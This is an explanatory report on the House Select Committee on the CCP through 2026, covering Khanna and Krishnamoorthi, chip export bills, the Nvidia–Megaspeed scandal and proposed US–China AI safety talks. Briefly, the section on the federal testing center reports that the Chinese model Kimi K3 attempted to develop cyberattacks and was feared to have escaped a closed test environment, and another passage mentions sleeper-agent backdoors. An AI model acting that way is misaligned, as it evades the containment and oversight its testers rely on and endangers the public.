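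### Khanna takes over

Krishnamoorthi announced on January 5, 2026, that he would step down as ranking member. He gave no reason in his statement, but The Washington Times (2026) noted that he was running for the seat of retiring Senator Dick Durbin. Running meant giving up his House seat, and his term ends on January 3, 2027. He remained on the committee and was still questioning witnesses at its hearings in September.

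Khanna represents Silicon Valley, but he talks about China mainly as a cause of lost factory jobs. The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats* (2026) quotes him blaming "unfettered globalism" for the trade deficit and the decline of factory towns. He was an early supporter of the law that became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $53 billion for U.S. semiconductor manufacturing and research. He had also broken with fellow Democrats on several China measures. The Nation (2026), a left-wing magazine that considers the committee paranoid, described his approach to China as more sober and noted that in 2025 he had joined the first House delegation to visit since 2019.

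Krishnamoorthi and Khanna both gave statements before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, which appear in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026). Krishnamoorthi told Trump not to trade away export controls that slow China's military modernisation and help the United States win in AI. Khanna did not mention chips or export controls. He wanted Trump to confront the dumping of cheap Chinese goods, and he set out a domestic programme with an industrial development bank, 1,000 trade schools and profit-sharing for workers. Both men opposed any concession over Taiwan.

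In May, Krishnamoorthi saw only risk in a Trump–Xi summit. Before the previous one, in autumn 2025, he had seen "potential opportunity hidden among considerable risk," according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

Khanna first approached AI through its effect on jobs, which he asked about at the June 2025 hearing. That September he told an interviewer that the trouble with AI regulation was that "we have no regulation," according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025). In an article for Fox News, he wrote that he was "not an AI doomer" but an "AI democratist". He wanted human drivers to stay in trucks even as self-driving trucks became safer and more efficient. By the following autumn he had moved much closer to the doomers' position and was calling for a global pause on AGI.

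### Tariffs, research money and industrial policy

The Democrats objected to how Trump used trade policy, not to tariffs on China as such. In the May priorities, Haley Stevens of Michigan wanted tariff rollbacks "off the table" until Beijing stopped its unfair practices, and she was promoting a bill to keep Chinese cars out of the country. Shontel Brown of Ohio asked for tariffs that defend American producers without leaving them to bear the cost. The Democrats said the administration had consulted neither the public nor Congress about a possible deal, and Khanna said it had yet to confront Chinese dumping.

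They also wanted China to buy more American crops. Krishnamoorthi asked for fair access for Illinois soybeans and corn, while Brown warned that Brazil and Argentina were taking over the Chinese market. Tariffs on steel or cars could make this harder, because Beijing can respond by buying its soybeans elsewhere. The Democrats did not say whether they would give up the tariffs or the crop sales first.

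The majority largely shared the Democrats' view of Chinese imports. On September 16, 2026, Moolenaar's committee held a hearing on import controls, which restrict Chinese goods in the American market. The hearing covered how the government had used them before and how it could combine them with industrial policy to strengthen American manufacturing, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. Six Democrats, including Krishnamoorthi, Stevens and Brown, questioned the witnesses. In November, Khanna and Moolenaar released a joint report, *Rigging the Game*, on how China had undermined Western manufacturing, the committee's Democrats announced. Their collaboration suggests that the parties agreed about the harm.

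They disagreed more about what the government should build at home. Khanna wanted a public bank and new public institutions. At the June 2025 hearing, Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, had praised Stargate, a $500 billion data-center plan that Trump promoted. Nunn stressed partnership with business and said the government could not do the job alone. His approach is also industrial policy, but private companies choose where most of the money goes.

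They disagreed about electricity in a similar way. Torres said China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about eight times as much as the United States, and he attacked the Republican budget bill for all but repealing the tax credits for clean energy. Moran agreed that AI needed far more power but did not mind where it came from. If Torres was right that clean sources supplied 90% of new American capacity, he had the stronger argument, at least for the short term, because a government that needs electricity quickly has little reason to discourage the kind that companies are already building.

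Democrats also objected to cuts in research funding. Krishnamoorthi said in June 2025 that 70% of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad, and that the country would harm itself by deporting such people or defunding the National Science Foundation. Jill Tokuda pointed to proposed cuts of up to 20% of the staff and more than $325 million at NIST, the federal standards institute. No Republican at the hearing defended or criticised the cuts, but Moolenaar asked Clark how the country could welcome foreign innovators without putting itself at risk. Clark suggested starting with skilled students at universities.

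The Democrats returned to the subject in 2026 at a hearing on research security, the protection of federally funded science from foreign theft. The committee's Democrats report that Khanna asked about staff losses at the National Science Foundation's research security office after the administration's push for resignations and early retirements. The office had only ten people at the end of 2024. The staff losses were probably the Democrats' most effective argument on research, because the majority itself considered research security urgent.

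### Distillation, smuggling and the federal testing center

Both parties took Chinese theft for granted at the April 16, 2026, hearing on how China was acquiring advanced AI despite the export controls. Moolenaar said in his opening statement, quoted by the South China Morning Post, that China was willing to "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot." André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, made a similar case in his own opening statement, citing a recent indictment for chip smuggling and efforts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. But he also wanted protection for workers displaced by AI, for civil rights and for communities facing higher utility bills.

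Khanna asked the witnesses whether distillation was the biggest threat. Their answers appear in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said distillation was a major issue, but so was access to computing power. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, said Chinese companies collect the outputs of American models and then need powerful chips to train on them. On that account, stopping either one would slow the other, so a strict chip policy also gives some protection against copying.

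Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, was more worried about the theft of a finished model's weights, which would make distillation unnecessary.

Khanna then turned to safety, asking whether the government should strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office within NIST that tests AI models, "in terms of safety regulations and security regulations". This was one of his main requests, and Mahmood, a witness from Trump's side of politics, supported it by proposing a budget of $50 million to $100 million a year. Chan agreed. Mahmood did not say he wanted new rules, however, and Republicans can much more easily accept a center that tests models at the companies' invitation than one that can block a release.

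The committee also issued a report on China's acquisition of AI that day. The Democrats' account of the hearing does not mention it, although each party had issued its own release announcing *DeepSeek Unmasked* a year earlier. The omission suggests that the majority produced the April report, but does not prove it.

In May 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi jointly asked Commerce to give CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, a larger role in understanding and predicting China's progress, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Select Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025). On August 13, 2026, Khanna wrote to Lutnick about the center under his own name, according to the committee Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). He cited reports that the White House had ousted two of the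 center's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, that it had been blocked from publishing assessments, and that it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He asked Lutnick to justify each of these steps by September 1.

Khanna also objected that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His more serious example was Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI and its British counterpart had found that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks, and security experts feared that it had escaped from a closed test environment. Khanna added that some experts thought China was only three to six months behind. Clark had wanted agreed tests by the summer of 2026, but CAISI, the office best placed to write them, had no permanent director that summer.

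### The proposed agreement with Beijing

Seth Moulton of Massachusetts, a Democrat, had already proposed an AI treaty at the June 2025 hearing, asking for something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most dangerous uses. Mahnken told him "we are so far from that at this point," because nobody knew how AI would develop, and advised starting with allies. Beall was more open to the idea and said the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, while continuing to compete in everything else.

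Khanna took this up before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. In a speech in New York on September 21, he called for safeguards between the two countries to keep humans in control of AI. Two days later, all eleven Democrats on the committee urged Trump to make AI a central topic of his meeting with Xi, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. Other Democrats had written similar letters. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) announced one on September 18. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* (Senate Commerce Committee) describes another from 17 senators, who wanted a formal agreement on how the most advanced models are developed, tested and used.

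On September 23 Khanna also held an unofficial hearing online. The Democrats of the House Select Committee on the CCP said in their notice that the hearing would call for an agreement to "responsibly pace" AI development and to address loss of control and misalignment, in which AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. One witness was Miriam Vogel, head of EqualAI, an AI governance group. Revell reported in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (2026) that she cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents had escalated into crises, and that she wanted oversight at every stage of a system's life. Her evidence supports supervising American companies but has little bearing on whether Beijing would keep to an agreement.

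Khanna described the terms again at another unofficial hearing in December, reported in IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). He listed five principles that he had set out at the Democrats' previous such hearing, apparently the September one:

- a global pause on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself;
- a global pause on AGI;
- mandatory kill switches;
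- mandatory auditing;
- "robust verification to ensure Beijing plays by these rules."

The list includes no method for verifying a pause. Inspectors could probably count the chips in a large data center and measure its electricity use, which would help them find a very big training run. Self-improvement would be harder to spot, because the same chips that answer customers' questions can also run AI agents that do research. Audits of finished models are slow. Clark told the committee in 2025 that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a model for a "sleeper agent", harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger word.

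Kill switches are harder to make work in China, where leading companies publish the weights of their models. A developer can turn off a model on its own servers, but not copies that others have downloaded. An effective kill-switch rule would therefore have to restrict open release, which would affect Chinese companies more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Sceptics could also doubt China's motives. Moolenaar, who portrayed China as stealing what it could not buy, would not readily accept its word. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each government saw the other as the problem. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, did not expect a treaty from the talks that September either. It argued that the two sides should still share their worries about losing control and begin to discuss slowing development, since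 it would be more foolish not to try. That is a reasonable case for talks and doesn't depend on trust, but Khanna was asking for much more than talks.

Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The Democrats thus got AI onto the agenda, though a channel for discussion does not limit what anyone may build. On September 29 Khanna pressed leading Chinese AI companies, among others, to follow up on his hearing. By December he conceded that a comprehensive treaty would not come soon with Trump in the White House. He proposed quicker steps in three areas, beginning with protecting the internet from AI-driven cyberattacks. He also complained that freely downloadable Chinese models had far fewer safeguards than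 American ones.

### Whether a pause fits with chip controls

The Democrats wanted this agreement without giving China better chips in return. Around the time of the summit, Tokuda led a letter asking Trump to halt any concessions on advanced AI chips (Maui Now, *Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America’s AI advantage*, 2026).

The two policies can support each other. A country with fewer advanced chips has less capacity to cheat on a pause, and a country that is ahead can slow down with less risk. Khanna made a version of the second point in December, when he said the United States could not regulate and tax AI if Chinese models became the default. But his August letter put the American lead at three to six months, so a secret Chinese project could catch up during a half-year American pause.

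The case against combining chip controls with an AI safety agreement is that Beijing would have to accept limits while Washington kept the embargo. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that racing China and denying it chips misreads the competition altogether. Controls also push Chinese companies towards Huawei, whose chips don't appear in American sales records, so inspectors would need more cooperation from Beijing to find them. And China might well demand access to Nvidia's best chips in return for accepting limits. Krishnamoorthi had objected in 2025 to trading security controls for magnets and tariff relief. His argument does not rule out trading chip access for a verified limit on dangerous AI, since that limit would itself improve security, but Tokuda's letter left little room for such a deal.

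Washington can also offer its own restraint. A pause on self-improving AI would bind American companies first, because they are closest to building it. Chinese companies could keep catching up, though more slowly under chip controls, until they reached the same limit. That may give Beijing more reason to accept a pause than the sceptics suppose, but it also gives Republicans who worry about speed more reason to oppose one.

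## Chip legislation and the Nvidia inquiry, January to December 2026

Krishnamoorthi's own bill on chip exports never attracted a Republican cosponsor, but he had more success with bipartisan bills. On January 12, 2026, a week after he announced that he would step down as ranking member, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which he had cosponsored from the start, by 369 votes to 22. All 22 opponents were Republicans. On March 26 the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve the Chip Security Act, of which he was also an original cosponsor. Of two further bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act covers congressional review of chip sales and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. By early December, after a scandal at Nvidia had turned many more Republicans against the company, congressional leaders had agreed to put most of this legislation into the National Defense Authorization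 Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill.

### How the bills would work

A Shanghai company that rents time on a Blackwell chip in Malaysia needs no export licence because it imports nothing. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for that kind of use, as it does for exports. Officials would still have to decide which chips and customers to cover, so the act would not ban any rental by itself. Commerce issued its own rule on remote access in November 2026, but it could drop that rule as quickly as it dropped the H20 ban.

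Chinese companies already use this route. Huang told House members on December 1 that they "do have access to American cloud service providers in Southeast Asia" and that those providers had Blackwell chips, according to IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026).

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that are exported lawfully and then disappear. It would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad, as Faisal explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One way to locate a chip is to time its replies to a server in a known place. The server sends a request that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres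 away. That is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. The method can't find a disconnected chip, but a chip that stops replying would give inspectors a reason to visit.

Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block a licence for an advanced chip. A sale would go ahead if Congress did nothing, whereas Krishnamoorthi's bill of August 2025 would have stopped every sale that Congress did not approve. If the review works like the one for arms sales, the president could also veto a resolution against a sale, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In 2019 Congress voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and went ahead with the sales. The review would therefore do little to stop a determined president, although officials would have to defend a sale before it happened.

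The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Because the machines need spare parts and maintenance, a servicing ban would also have affected those already in Chinese factories. Negotiators softened the ban, so ASML would instead need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Because the act sets allies a deadline, it depends less on their trust, which Krishnamoorthi and Meeks had feared losing in 2025.

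Moolenaar backed all four bills. On November 12 he, Mast and Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, called on Congress to pass them in the NDAA, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Krishnamoorthi had put his name to two of the bills, and in *DeepSeek Unmasked* he had already asked for wider equipment controls.

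### The objections

In July lawmakers added three of the bills, AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH, to the NDAA. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). By September, according to Mills in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026), Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. The companies had reason to expect success because in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill.

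Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving such measures out to avoid harming the AI chip industry. A large defense bill is a poor place to debate the details of chip policy, and it is hard for members who dislike one provision to vote against the whole bill. But Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, while the Remote Access Security Act was still waiting in the Senate ten months after the House passed it. The votes on two of the bills were also lopsided, which makes it hard to argue that supporters were hiding measures nobody wanted.

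The cost to Nvidia is probably smaller than the company suggested in its lobbying. It had already left China out of its forecasts, though it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. Limits on remote access could cost it more, since data centers in Southeast Asia buy its chips partly to serve Chinese customers. ASML has more at stake in China, where it expects to earn about 20% of its revenue this year.

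Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, supports the three bills in the defense package. She said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show where it goes. Nvidia moved towards her position on November 30, when it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who leads the AI OVERWATCH effort in the Senate, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

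### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, is under investigation for smuggling chips to China and denies any wrongdoing, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Huang believed the chips it bought included Blackwells.

*Ro Khanna calls for Howard Lutnick impeachment over Nvidia scandal* (Hanson, 2026) describes conflicting reports about whether she worked for Chinese intelligence. The *New York Times*, citing people familiar with American intelligence, reported that she had stayed in contact with an official of China's Ministry of State Security. CNN reported that officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence, and that the intelligence gathered so far did not prove she was spying. Nobody has charged her with an offence.

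The government was slow to act against Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in 2025, but Commerce added it to the Entity List only on November 23, 2026, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. By then the scandal was public and members of both parties were demanding action.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Commerce "had the pen" on the listing while other agencies pressed it to act. CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026) shows that Bessent was blaming Lutnick as early as November 13. But his account is incomplete. Listing a firm takes only a majority of the departments involved, so the others should have been able to outvote Commerce. Perhaps nobody called a vote, or Commerce held up the result.

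On December 3 CBS published a more serious allegation. Four people familiar with Commerce's export-enforcement arm said that Lutnick and Kessler, the head of BIS, had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Dozens of investigations stalled in 2025, according to the report, and some investigators took their leads to the FBI. Lutnick answered "Fake News!", and a spokesman told CBS that the claims of interference were false.

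House investigators asked Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Commerce told *Newsweek* that Kessler had not given Nvidia prior authorisation to contact the investigators.

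Huang testified twice under oath that week. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He did not believe Megaspeed was responsible, and said the leaks occurred further down the supply chain, after Nvidia's own customers. Two days earlier, he had told the House that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed sites had found no evidence of smuggling. But he could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold the company or what checks it had made, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

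A site visit shows which chips are in the building that day, but it is a poor way to find out who is using them remotely. If Megaspeed did send chips to China, the tracking in the Chip Security Act might have exposed it. If it kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, tracking would have shown every chip where it was supposed to be, and only limits on remote access would have helped. Huang defended Nvidia by saying that its chips pass through many hands, with "too many points of leakages". That is also a good argument for tracking the chips themselves, since checking the first buyer reveals little about later buyers.

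### What Krishnamoorthi and Khanna wanted

Krishnamoorthi gave Bloomberg Television an interview published on November 15. EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026) reports that he wanted the current Congress to tighten the controls before it finished in December. He said that legislation he had steered through the House was pending in the Senate. He didn't name it, but he almost certainly meant the Remote Access Security Act, which fits that description. He was a cosponsor of that bill and in the minority, so "steered" overstates his role.

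He also wanted an investigation into any damage to national security, including what Alice Huang had learned about American secrets, what Jensen Huang knew about any movement of advanced chips to China, and whether barred Chinese companies had used chips remotely through her data centers. Krishnamoorthi thought she was "probably closer to somebody who was an asset", but the intelligence CNN described does not support so strong a conclusion. His question about remote use was more valuable, because the answer would matter even if she had no connection to any spy agency.

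He accused Trump and Lutnick of refusing to blacklist Megaspeed, and eight days later Commerce blacklisted the company. When asked, he said Lutnick should leave office if Bessent's account was accurate. He wanted Trump to raise chips and AI regulation on his upcoming trip to China, preferably without Huang in the delegation, but said American enforcement should not wait for Chinese cooperation.

Khanna asked Huang in person about sales of Blackwells to Megaspeed at the House interview on December 1. Huang said he believed the sales had taken place, that Nvidia no longer sold to the company, and that Blackwell was "considered a last-generation product now." Khanna also asked about Nvidia's dependence on Huang, who has 60 direct reports and no named successor, and how Huang could keep a future president from thinking the AI industry would collapse without him. Huang replied that Nvidia prefers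 to prepare several possible successors and let the board choose. Khanna had a point, since Huang's apparent indispensability helps explain why the White House intervened in the affairs of a company that its own officials regulate.

Two days later, hours after Huang's Senate testimony, Khanna called for Lutnick's impeachment. In a video, he cited the CBS report, which Lutnick denied, and said that Lutnick had "killed investigations and refused to enforce the law". Krishnamoorthi's conditional demand was easier to defend, because CBS relied on unnamed people and *Newsweek* had not verified the network's findings. Khanna did not say whether he would file articles of impeachment. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but conviction takes two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate has never convicted a cabinet secretary.

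### Two inquiries and one policy

Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford wrote their November letters without Democratic co-signers. They asked Huang, Teter and Kessler to appear before Congress but did not write to Lutnick. Moolenaar and Mast later released the interview transcript with a statement accusing Huang of "willful blindness". The excerpts they chose concern his security clearance, his ignorance of Chinese intelligence and his willingness to sell wherever the law allowed, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

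Democrats outside the Select Committee also challenged the administration. House Democrats demanded to know whether Nvidia or senior officials had improperly influenced the federal inquiry into Megaspeed. At the joint interview, Meeks asked about Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom, made a month before Trump allowed the H200 sales. Huang said the two were unrelated. Warren told the Senate Banking Committee that a main question was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

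Some Republicans were willing to ask the same question. After Lutnick backed out of an earlier commitment to testify, Thom Tillis of North Carolina said Lutnick should resign if he could not manage basic accountability. On December 3 the Banking Committee approved Tillis's motion allowing its Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, to subpoena Lutnick if he missed a hearing on December 17. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had written the subpoena. Lutnick has promised to attend.

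Republicans' position had changed greatly since 2025, when, by Warren's account, none of them would help Democrats get Huang to testify. Now Republican chairs were questioning him under oath, and Scott told the hearing that the two parties were "of one mind" on national security. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes many Republicans signalling support for tighter controls in late November. The parties had largely agreed on the remedy but still disagreed about how much Trump's own officials were to blame.

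### The defense bill and the next House

On December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Scott approved adding three of the bills to the NDAA. He had not signalled support for them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed from a lawmaker. As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final text.

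| Bill | What it would do in the NDAA |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict remote access; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China and require permission to service restricted ones there |

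The AI OVERWATCH text covers remote access in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. The package does not include the Remote Access Security Act, the fourth bill the chairmen had asked for, as a separate bill. Krishnamoorthi might therefore get much of what he wanted without his bill becoming law.

The ban on Blackwell sales is less strict than it sounds. If it took effect in December 2026 and lasted only the minimum period, it would expire around June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends. Commerce could also keep licensing the H200 case by case, subject to the new review.

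Trump would still have to sign the bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested on December 3 that he might have to bargain, implying that he had not yet agreed. A veto would be risky, since Congress overrode his veto of an earlier NDAA in January 2021.

If the package fails, the bills expire with this Congress and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next. Democrats take over the House on January 3, 2027, with at least 259 of its 435 seats, and they will also control the Senate and its Banking Committee. They could then subpoena Lutnick or Nvidia without Republican help. Warren has said that in the new Congress she will also fight to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence", though she can expect less Republican support on that than on chips.

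The Select Committee's mandate expires with this Congress, so the new Democratic majority will have to decide whether to renew it. If it does, Khanna would be the obvious choice for chair, which would give him the subpoena power that Moolenaar has now.
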